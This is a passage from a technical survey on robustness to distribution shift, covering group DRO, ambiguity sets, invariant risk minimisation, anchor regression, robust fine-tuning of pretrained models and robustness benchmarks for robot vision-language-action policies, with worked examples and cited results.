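Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Some of the gain on Waterbirds came from a correction for group size. Small groups overfit more, so the researchers added C/√n to the training loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With a strong L2 penalty, this correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

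Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, explained the failure more generally. Large networks can behave differently on training and test data, so a method that equalises losses in training may not equalise them in use. They proved that training under differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the model, keeps behaviour on training and test data similar. They also found that adding noise to the gradients without the formal privacy guarantee gave results competitive with the best methods on five datasets.

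### Comparisons with simpler methods

Much of group DRO's advantage disappears against well-tuned alternatives. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with discarding data until all groups were as small as the smallest. The comparison used the same three datasets and a dataset of online comments. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for discarding data, 78.4% for sampling the groups equally often and 73.5% for ERM. Discarding data was seven times faster than group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where it beat the next best method by 8.4 points.

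Their ERM networks reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, much better than those of Sagawa and colleagues. They had searched over more training settings and selected all models by accuracy on the worst group of a validation set. When they selected by average accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing between models than for training them.

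Retraining only a network's last layer can also improve worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and reached 73.8% accuracy in the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background. Refitting that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group matched or beat the best earlier methods with a fraction of the computation.

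Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the benefit mainly to the balance of that small set. Retraining the last layer on data as unbalanced as the original training set did not improve on ERM. But the balance need not be exact. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that several retraining methods kept their worst-group accuracy with fewer of the costly minority examples.

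Last-layer retraining can only use features that the network already has. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that the models remained susceptible to misleading features. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected such errors better than last-layer retraining, but not as well as two newer correction methods. Group DRO probably did better than last-layer retraining because it can change the whole network and uses all the training data.

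No method works best on every problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The algorithms improved robustness to only some kinds of change in the groups, and higher worst-group accuracy came with worse results on other important measures.

### How large the set should be

A large ambiguity set may include distributions that could never occur. Qiao and Peng (2023), in *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that training against these makes models too pessimistic, and that the group with the highest loss need not resemble the unseen conditions. They therefore build a graph of related groups, such as neighbouring US states for weather prediction, and keep the adversary's weights close to a distribution that favours groups central to the graph. This helps if the graph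 reflects how conditions vary.

Another solution is to have the adversary generate realistic data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) defines the set of distributions through diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The adversary may use any diffusion model that fits the training data to within a fixed tolerance. When predicting renewable energy for places and years other than those in the training data, the average squared error was 0.045 for ordinary training, 0.034 for Wasserstein DRO, 0.029 for KL-based DRO and 0.016 for the diffusion method.

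Most theoretical work sets the radius to cover sampling error, making the ball around the n training examples just large enough to contain, with high probability, the distribution that produced them. For Wasserstein balls in d > 2 dimensions, this radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists less cautious choices, including resampling the data (the bootstrap) and testing several radii on validation data. Conformal prediction, which turns past errors into prediction regions, can provide a starting value, but *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that the resulting ball may not contain the true distribution.

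A radius that covers only sampling error goes to zero as data accumulate, while a shift between training and use does not. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, therefore studied the loss under the target distribution directly. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the training and target distributions. The excess loss is the loss in use minus the lowest loss any model could achieve there. Apart from sampling error and a term common to both methods, it is at most

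LW for ERM, and L · max(W − r, 0) + Λ(r) for DRO.

The first term for DRO covers the part of the shift that lies outside the ball, and it is zero once r reaches W. The penalty Λ(r) is the largest possible increase, within the ball, in the loss of the model that is best for the training distribution. This penalty grows with r, so a larger radius is not always better.

Both expressions are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for DRO does not prove that DRO performs better. Since Λ(r) can be as large as rL, the DRO bound may be no lower than the ERM bound. With unlimited data, ERM finds the model that defines Λ, so its excess loss also satisfies the DRO bound at r = W.

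Li, Mao and colleagues give an example in which DRO does not help. The loss is |1 − xz|, where x is the decision, between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in training. ERM chooses x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. They compare this with robust satisficing, which allows a training loss up to ε above the minimum and, within that limit, chooses the decision whose loss grows most slowly as the distribution shifts. With ε = 0.6, it chooses x = 0.4. Its loss is then 0.2 instead of 1 if z becomes 2 in use, but 0.6 instead of 0 if z stays at 1.

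The better method depends on what engineers know about the shift. If they know its size but not its direction, they can set r = W, and DRO is the better choice in theory. If they know the direction but greatly underestimate the size, robust satisficing can have the lower limit. In the paper's inventory problem, where demand rises by an uncertain amount, robust satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and planners had greatly underestimated the rise. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO cost less when planners had overestimated the rise.

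### Outliers and wrong labels

An adversary that puts more weight on high losses also does so for mistakes in the data. In the KL example, τ was 0.25 and a typical calm flight had a loss of 0.05. If a faulty sensor gives one flight a loss of 3, its weight is exp(2.95/0.25), or over 100,000, times that of a typical calm flight. A larger radius makes the problem worse.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat errors in the training data separately from later shift. They assume that someone has replaced a share ε of the training examples with arbitrary points, and that the target distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution. For a convex Lipschitz loss applied to a linear combination of the inputs, duality turns the worst-case loss into an average loss plus a penalty on the coefficients.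 Their algorithm updates the model using weighted averages of the inputs, which it computes with a robust estimator to limit the effect of outliers.

Given enough samples and inputs of bounded variance, the model trained by this method is proven to come within an error proportional to √ε of the best worst-case loss on clean data, where ε is the share of bad examples. Reducing that share from 4% to 1% halves the guaranteed error. The method reduces to standard DRO when there is no bad data and to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when there is no shift. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

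Hanselle and colleagues instead describe training on the most favourable distribution in the set. This gives less weight to examples with high losses, which suits errors that entered the data before training. It is risky when those examples are correct but rare, such as the gusty flights, because a high loss can come from either a rare condition or a faulty sensor.

One framework describes a robust method by the distribution at the centre of the set, the set itself, and whether the method assumes the best or the worst case within it. Some combinations of methods add nothing. For example, Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, leaves the solution unchanged in linear least squares, although it can change the solution under other losses. In experiments on images and on models of human preferences, suitable combinations often beat the best single method, but the best choice varied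 with the task, the measure of success and the validation data.

### Shifts outside the set

DRO's guarantee applies only if the ambiguity set contains the target distribution. A set made of mixtures of fixed groups does not cover changes in the distribution within a group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested this kind of shift on census data, predicting whether a person earns over $50,000. The training data contained equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data had the original proportions. ERM's accuracy was 55% on average and 8% in the worst group, and DRO without groups also did very poorly. A version of group DRO that lets the distribution within each group vary did better than ERM, DRO and standard group DRO.

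Like importance weighting, f-divergence balls and mixtures of groups cannot cover inputs missing from the training data, such as the drone's descents at 2 m/s. A Wasserstein ball can include them, but if the training speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s and the landing speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, its radius must be at least 1 m/s, the full width of the training range. Training must then also protect against every other shift up to that size, including many that no landing would produce.

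## Learning what stays the same across environments

Group DRO protects a model trained on data from several hospitals only against mixtures of those hospitals' data. A new hospital may not match any mixture, for example because a pattern that helped prediction at all the old hospitals is reversed there. Invariance methods compare the hospitals and keep only the relations between input and output that are the same at all of them. Each hospital, camera or wind condition that supplies data is called an environment or domain.

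Suppose a model must detect a disease from X-rays, and half the patients at every hospital have it. The presence or absence of a lesion matches the diagnosis in 75% of cases at every hospital. Some scanners print a mark on the image. Because of how staff assign patients to scanners, the presence or absence of the mark matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases at hospital A, 90% at hospital B, and only 10% at a new hospital, C. The lesion and the mark are independent given the diagnosis.

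With equal amounts of data from A and B, a model that follows the mark is right in 85% of training cases and 10% of cases at C. A model that follows the lesion is right in 75% of cases at every hospital. ERM selects the model that follows the mark. Group DRO does too, because that model's accuracy at the worse training hospital is 80%, which is still above 75%.

### Matching the distribution of features

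Adversarial feature alignment trains a network to compute features from which nobody could tell where a scan was made. It has a feature extractor φ, a classifier w that predicts the disease and a domain classifier d that guesses the hospital. The objective is to

minimise over φ and w the maximum over d of [disease loss(w, φ) − κ · hospital loss(d, φ)],

where κ sets the strength of the alignment. The domain classifier tries to lower the hospital loss, while the feature extractor tries to raise it. Networks usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient on the way back.

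Alignment reduces the distance term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) points out that the last term, the error of the ideal joint model, also depends on the features and may grow as the distance shrinks.

Alignment fails in the X-ray example. Half the scans at each hospital carry the mark, so the network can't tell the hospitals apart from the mark alone. It can't tell them apart from the lesion either, but the mark predicts the disease better in training, so the network keeps the mark.

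Different disease rates cause another problem. Suppose half the patients are ill at one hospital and 90% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, the model must diagnose the disease equally often at both. A model that is always right at the first hospital then misses at least 40% of the patients at the second, so its accuracy there is at most 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues give this example with a limit of 20%, which appears to be a slip.)

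A conditional version matches the features separately among ill and healthy patients. It rejects the mark, because 80% of ill patients have it at A and 90% at B, and it keeps the lesion. But it may also reject a useful feature, such as lesion size. If one hospital treats more advanced cases, its ill patients have larger lesions, even if a lesion of a given size indicates illness equally well at every hospital.

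### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, compares what the features imply about the output. It looks for features Φ for which one classifier w is optimal in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w the sum over environments e of R_e(w ∘ Φ),
subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. A mark means an 80% chance of disease at A and 90% at B, so no classifier based on the mark alone is optimal at both. A lesion means a 75% chance at both hospitals, so it satisfies the constraint.

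Checking the constraint exactly would require a separate optimisation for each environment at every training step. The practical version instead multiplies the model's output by a factor w, fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of each environment's loss with respect to that factor:

minimise over Φ the sum over e of { R_e(Φ) + κ · [dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }.

A nonzero slope means that making the predictions more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment. In the example, a model trained on both hospitals that relies on the mark makes its predictions with 85% confidence, which is too high for A and too low for B. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to only 0.015. The model's total loss is 0.28 lower than that of a model based on the lesion, so κ must exceed about 19 for the lesion-based model to have the lower penalized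 loss. One cannot tell from the data from A and B alone that κ should be so large.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with the same frequencies as the X-ray example. The digit's shape corresponds to the lesion and its colour to the mark. ERM reached 87% accuracy in training and 17% in the test environment, while IRM reached 71% and 67%. A network given only grey images reached about 73% in both settings, and the theoretical limit without colour is 75%.

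### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, proposed by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues in 2018, lets the designer choose a degree of invariance between ordinary and causal regression. An anchor is an observed variable, such as the hospital, that affects the other data without being affected by them. The method splits each prediction error into the average error at that hospital and the remainder, and then minimises

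average of (remainder)² + γ · average of (hospital's average error)².

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the average error must approach zero at every hospital. This is the condition behind instrumental-variable regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects. For values in between, the solution minimises the worst-case error over shifts that have the same direction as the differences between the hospitals and are up to √γ times as large. Anchor regression is a form of DRO whose ambiguity set comes from the observed differences.

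Suppose disease severity equals lesion size plus noise, and the scanner mark's brightness equals severity plus more noise and an offset of +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B. Both noises have variance 1. The best predictor of severity puts weight 1/(2 + γ) on brightness and the rest on lesion size.

| γ | Weight on brightness | Squared error at A and B | Squared error at offset 3 | Squared error at offset 10 |
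|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| infinite (causal regression) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary regression is best if nothing changes, and causal regression is best if the change is very large. For moderate changes, an intermediate value of γ does better than both. However, the guarantee covers only shifts in averages. In the original example, the mark is equally common at hospitals A and B, so the average error is zero at both, and anchor regression still uses the mark for any γ.

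### How many environments are needed

IRM succeeded on Colored MNIST with two training environments and one unstable feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed the case of more unstable features. In their model, the average of each feature depends on the diagnosis. This relation is the same at every hospital for stable features but varies for the d unstable ones. They proved that if the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution is the best stable predictor only if there are more than d training environments, even with unlimited data from each environment.

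With too few environments, a combination of unstable features can look stable. Let the diagnosis y be +1 or −1, and suppose two marks, each with variance 1, have averages of 2y and y at hospital A, and y and 2y at hospital B. Each mark's reliability differs between the hospitals, but their sum averages 3y at both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal at both and satisfies the IRM constraint. The sum gives the right diagnosis in 98% of cases, compared with 84% for a stable feature with average y and variance 1. At a new hospital where both marks average −y, the sum is right in only 8% of cases. Data from a third hospital would expose the problem unless the averages there also added up to 3y. Images can contain far more unstable features than a dataset has hospitals.

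If the features are mixed in a non-linear way, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. The IRM penalty is tiny because almost no training inputs fall elsewhere. With 1,000 unstable features, the share can be below one in a trillion. At a sufficiently different hospital, almost all inputs do, and the model behaves like one trained with ERM. If the unstable relations are reversed there, its predictions are nearly always wrong.

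The construction proves that the penalty cannot rule out such a model, though training may not find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments. The failure disappears if the training environments cover the range of possible conditions, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or DRO to do just as well in that case.

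### Comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised algorithms on seven image datasets. The study held out each environment in turn as the target, tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. It selected the settings in three ways: by accuracy on unused data from the training environments, on a training environment left out for this purpose, or on the target environment. Designers cannot use the last method in practice because it requires labelled target data. The table shows percentage accuracy on the target environments.

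| Data used to select settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Adversarial alignment, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Left-out environment | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Target environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

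No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average. IRM had a large advantage only on Colored MNIST, and only when the researchers selected its settings using target data. Selecting settings on the training environments favours models that use colour, because colour predicts the label well there.

ERM also did better than in earlier studies. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best published method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. In six of the seven datasets, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct, so methods that remove unstable relations have less to correct.

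In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal version of the idea on 16 tasks with tabular data, including health, employment and education. Models that used all available inputs were more accurate on every task than models that used only likely causes of the outcome, both in the training environment and in new ones. Non-causal inputs can carry a lot of information, and dropping them helps only if their relation to the outcome changes enough.

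Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger gains on some tasks in a newer benchmark, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several types of signal, such as video and sound, to compare ERM with eight specialised methods, one of which uses adversarial alignment.

| Task | ERM | Adversarial alignment | Best specialised method | Trained on target data |
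|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under different operating conditions (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for adversarial alignment on three of the four tasks, but the best methods gained 5 points on kitchen actions and 8 on motor faults. It is hard to know which method to choose, because the best one for kitchen actions came last on motor faults, behind ERM. The variety of the training data also mattered a lot. With training data from only one operating condition of the motor, every method's accuracy was between 2% and 18% on one of the hardest transfers.

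### When the model should know the environment

Invariance discards information that could be useful in a known environment. At hospital C, reading the mark in reverse gives the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, compared with 75% for the lesion. Unlabelled scans are enough to discover the reversal if the lesion is still right in 75% of cases and is independent of the mark given the diagnosis. The lesion and the mark agree in 65% of scans at A, 70% at B and 30% at C. Under these assumptions, 30% agreement implies that the mark is right in only 10% of cases.

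Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study a form of concept shift in which the same input has different correct answers in different environments. Their method, domain-informed ERM, adds a description of the environment to the inputs and trains as usual. The description might be a patient population, an annotator's profile or a sample of unlabelled data.

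They proved a lower bound on how much the description helps the best possible classifier. Suppose that, given the input and the description, the most likely answer is always at least g more probable than the next. Suppose also that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input make different answers most likely with probability at least ε. Then the description lowers the error rate by at least gε/2. For example, suppose a shadow on an X-ray means a 90% chance of disease at half the hospitals and a 10% chance at the others. Then g is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 20 percentage points. The actual gain is 40 points, because the error rate falls from 50% to 10%.

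The largest gain in their experiments came on a task where annotators often disagreed about how positive a sentence was. Adding each annotator's profile raised a fine-tuned language model's accuracy from 49% to 91%. I would treat this figure with caution because the paper does not report whether the test annotators also labelled training sentences. If they did, the model may have used the dozen attributes in each profile, such as age, income and politics, to recognise individual annotators. The gain also depended on the model, and was less than one percentage point for a linear classifier on fixed features.

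In a test on product reviews, the model predicted star ratings by 1,334 reviewers who were absent from the training data. Each reviewer's description consisted of 20 of their other reviews. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%.

If one classifier is best in every environment, a description of the environment cannot improve a sufficiently flexible model. It can still help a limited one, for instance by letting a linear classifier use a different threshold in each environment. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using linear classifiers on features from pretrained models. The description raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 model, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. With CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, the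 gain was 0.4 percentage points for a small version and zero for a large one.

Forcing invariance on such a model can hurt its performance. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial alignment of CLIP's features gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because it erased useful details learned in pretraining. They therefore kept information about the environment in the features and encouraged invariance only in the final classification step. Some drone controllers instead use the same features in all winds and adapt the last layer to the current wind.

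## Training on broader data

Reweighting, worst-case training and invariance all work with a fixed set of training data. Engineers can instead broaden the data until they cover the conditions in which the predictor will be used. In the straight-line example, training on inputs from [0, 2] rather than [0, 1] gives the ideal joint line, which cuts the error on [1, 2] from 1.16 to 0.30 but raises it on [0, 1] from 0.07 to 0.30. A parabola would avoid this increase, so broad data are most useful with flexible models.

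### Augmentation and randomised simulation

The easiest way to widen a dataset is augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as blurred, darkened or cropped images, and gives each copy the same output as the original. This is valid only if the alteration doesn't change the correct output. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but mirroring an image of a robot's workspace changes the correct action from reaching right to reaching left.

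Augmentation covers only the alterations that designers think of. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) cites evidence that robustness to artificial alterations does not necessarily carry over to natural shifts, such as photographs from a different source.

In simulation, engineers can vary the physics as well as the images. Domain randomisation draws a new set of conditions ξ for each simulated trial, including mass, friction, sensor delay, lighting and textures. It then trains one policy π over all draws:

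minimise over π the average over ξ of J(π, ξ),

where J is the total cost of a trial. If the real robot's properties lie within the chosen ranges, it is just another draw. The policy minimises the average cost, so it may still fail in rare conditions, unlike a controller optimised for the worst dynamics in an ambiguity set.

Training on a wide range of conditions makes the policy a compromise between them. Suppose a robot must push a box 1 m, a push of strength u moves a box of mass m by u/m metres, and m is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The single push with the lowest average squared error has strength 1.2, which sends the light box 0.2 m too far and leaves the heavy one 0.4 m short. If the heavy box has mass 4 instead, the best strength is about 1.18 and the heavy box stops 0.71 m short. A policy that stores its last push can do better, because it can estimate the mass from how far the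 box moved and correct the error with a second push.

### Pretraining and effective robustness

Large-scale pretraining widens the data much further, by training a model on a huge and varied collection before anyone chooses the task. To measure whether this makes a model robust, one must allow for the fact that a more accurate model usually does better under shift too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore defined effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

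ρ(f) = accuracy of f under shift − β(ordinary accuracy of f),

where β is a curve fitted to standard models. Suppose standard models that score 75% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, score 63% on a newer test set. A model that scores 75% and 69% then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

A method can also raise this measure by lowering ordinary accuracy. The paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change a method makes to accuracy under shift. None of its 204 models scored high on both measures.

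CLIP, the model trained on images and captions from the web, lost only 6 points on the newer ImageNet test set, compared with 12 for most earlier models. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of this smaller drop. The possible causes were the size of the training set (400 million images), its distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss, which rewards matching each image with its own caption.

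Earlier work had ruled out the size of the training set, because training on random subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A model trained on these photographs with their captions had no more effective robustness than one trained on the same photographs with class labels. In a second experiment, on about 15 million web images, they trained a network on the images alone and obtained labels by searching the captions for class names. This nearly matched CLIP's training method without any language model. They concluded that almost all of the robustness came from the variety of the images. Captions helped indirectly, by allowing training on varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

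### Keeping robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which continues training on data for one task, can reduce this robustness. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proved that, if the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning every layer does worse than training only the last layer when the model is tested on inputs that vary in directions absent from the fine-tuning data.

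A small example shows why. Suppose the truth is y = x₁ + x₂, and a pretrained network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A new last layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. Training only v gives v = 1, which is right for every input. Training all the parameters together in small gradient steps gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits the fine-tuning data perfectly. But b₂ is still 1, so the model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂.

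The paper's remedy is to train the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage already fits the data, so the second changes nothing. In the paper's experiments, this order improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) instead averages the weights θ₀ of the pretrained model with the weights θ₁ of the fine-tuned one:

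θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1.

Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can keep most of the pretrained model's advantage under shift and most of the fine-tuned model's advantage on familiar data. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single network. Accuracy stays high all along the straight line between θ₀ and θ₁, although averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used the same averaging to combine the varied answers of an early training checkpoint with the accuracy of a later one.

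These methods can preserve only what the model learned in pretraining. Son and colleagues argue that common benchmarks overstate robustness, because web-scale pretraining data probably already contained images like those in the tests. When they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, it did worse the more a dataset's images and class names differed from ImageNet's (correlation −0.76).

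They also trained CLIP to forget a collection of photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, while a control model fine-tuned without the forgetting step scored 57.2%. Existing methods for robust fine-tuning also did much worse when they started from the model that had forgotten these images. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the forgetting step trained CLIP to make these images indistinguishable from random noise, which may do more damage than never showing them to it.

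### Robot policies in changed conditions

Vision-language-action models apply the same approach to control. Engineers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it on demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. Many of these models score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. That score is weak evidence of robustness, because LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where objects start.

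*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the conditions in seven ways, one at a time, and tested ten models and variants. The table shows success rates in percent for five of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera position | Robot's starting pose | Instruction wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
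| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Changes to the camera and to the arm's starting pose reduced success the most. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist raised OpenVLA-OFT's success after a camera change from 16.8% to 59.7%, because the wrist camera's view stays the same when someone moves the external camera. New wording had little effect, but this is weak evidence that the model follows instructions robustly. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and when Fei and colleagues named a different object in the instruction, success fell almost to zero.

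*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found even larger drops when the objects are moved or the task is modified. The success rates of OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5 fell from over 90% to near zero in most of these tests. The highest exception was π0.5's 38% success rate on one group of tasks after the objects had moved.

A model trained from scratch can beat a pretrained one in familiar conditions and still lose more of its success when conditions change. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained model π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model without robot or web pretraining, on 28 simulated tasks with 19 kinds of change. Both learned from 100 demonstrations per task. In unchanged conditions, ACT succeeded in 29% of one-armed and 45% of two-armed trials, compared with 21% and 13% for π0.5. Visual changes reduced ACT's success by about 29% on average and π0.5's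 by 8% to 10%. Pretraining made the policy less sensitive to appearance but did not make it good at the tasks. Random starting positions remained a problem for both models.

Morgan and colleagues also ran ACT on a real arm, in five tasks under seven conditions. Simulation predicted the absolute success rates only moderately well (R² = 0.49). It was better at predicting what share of the policy's normal success rate remained after each change, with an average error of 12 percentage points. The simulator models only rigid objects, so it cannot test robustness to soft materials or to much of how friction and contact behave in reality.

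Newer models still have these problems. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 270 new scenarios without further training. The average success rate was 32.9% on new scenarios of a familiar kind and 7.2% on unfamiliar kinds. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% overall. The best model, π0.5, scored 57.0%, ahead of models two to three times its size.

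Xiao and colleagues then combined several changes. On average, the models kept 16.5% of their normal success when only the robot's starting pose and the accuracy of its movements changed, and 2.9% with eight simultaneous changes to images, layout and control. The researchers had selected combinations that were hard for two reference models, so these figures describe adverse rather than typical conditions.

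*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, GR00T N1.5, on four long kitchen tasks. The study paired each trial under changed conditions with an unchanged trial that had the same starting state and random seed. The model's success rate was 73.8% in unchanged conditions.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 72.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| Turned external camera | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
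| Shifted robot base | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Blurred images | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |

The averages don't show all of the sensitivity. The mildest camera change left the success rate at 73.8%, but outcomes differed in 8 of the 80 pairs, with four successes becoming failures and four failures becoming successes. The starting rate also reflects task selection, because Wang and colleagues kept only the four of 16 candidate tasks in which the model succeeded at least 12 times in 20.

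### High success in settled conditions

Robots can nevertheless work reliably in a fixed setting. In "Gemini Robotics 2.5", Google DeepMind (November 2026) reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. None of the benchmarks above included that model, so it may be more robust than the models they covered. But it could achieve this result in a fixed setting without being more robust.

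A success rate is an average over the test conditions. A production line can keep the parts, lighting, camera and robot base nearly constant, so engineers can collect training data under almost the same conditions the robot will work in. The benchmarks deliberately change those conditions. Suppose a robot succeeds in 96% of picks under its usual conditions and 30% under changed ones. Its overall success rate stays above 90% as long as fewer than about 9% of picks are made under changed conditions.

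However, the failures happen in clusters, as they do for the driverless car in fog. If someone knocks the camera, the robot may fail in 70% of picks until someone notices and moves the camera back. In a factory, checking the camera's position every morning may be cheaper than training a policy for every position, but this isn't an option for a household robot.

### Missing data, shortcuts or a repairable mismatch

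If the failures come from missing data, more varied demonstrations should fix them. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful trajectories recorded under varied conditions. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The gain was probably smaller for starting poses because a new pose requires a different motion, whereas a new camera position does not.

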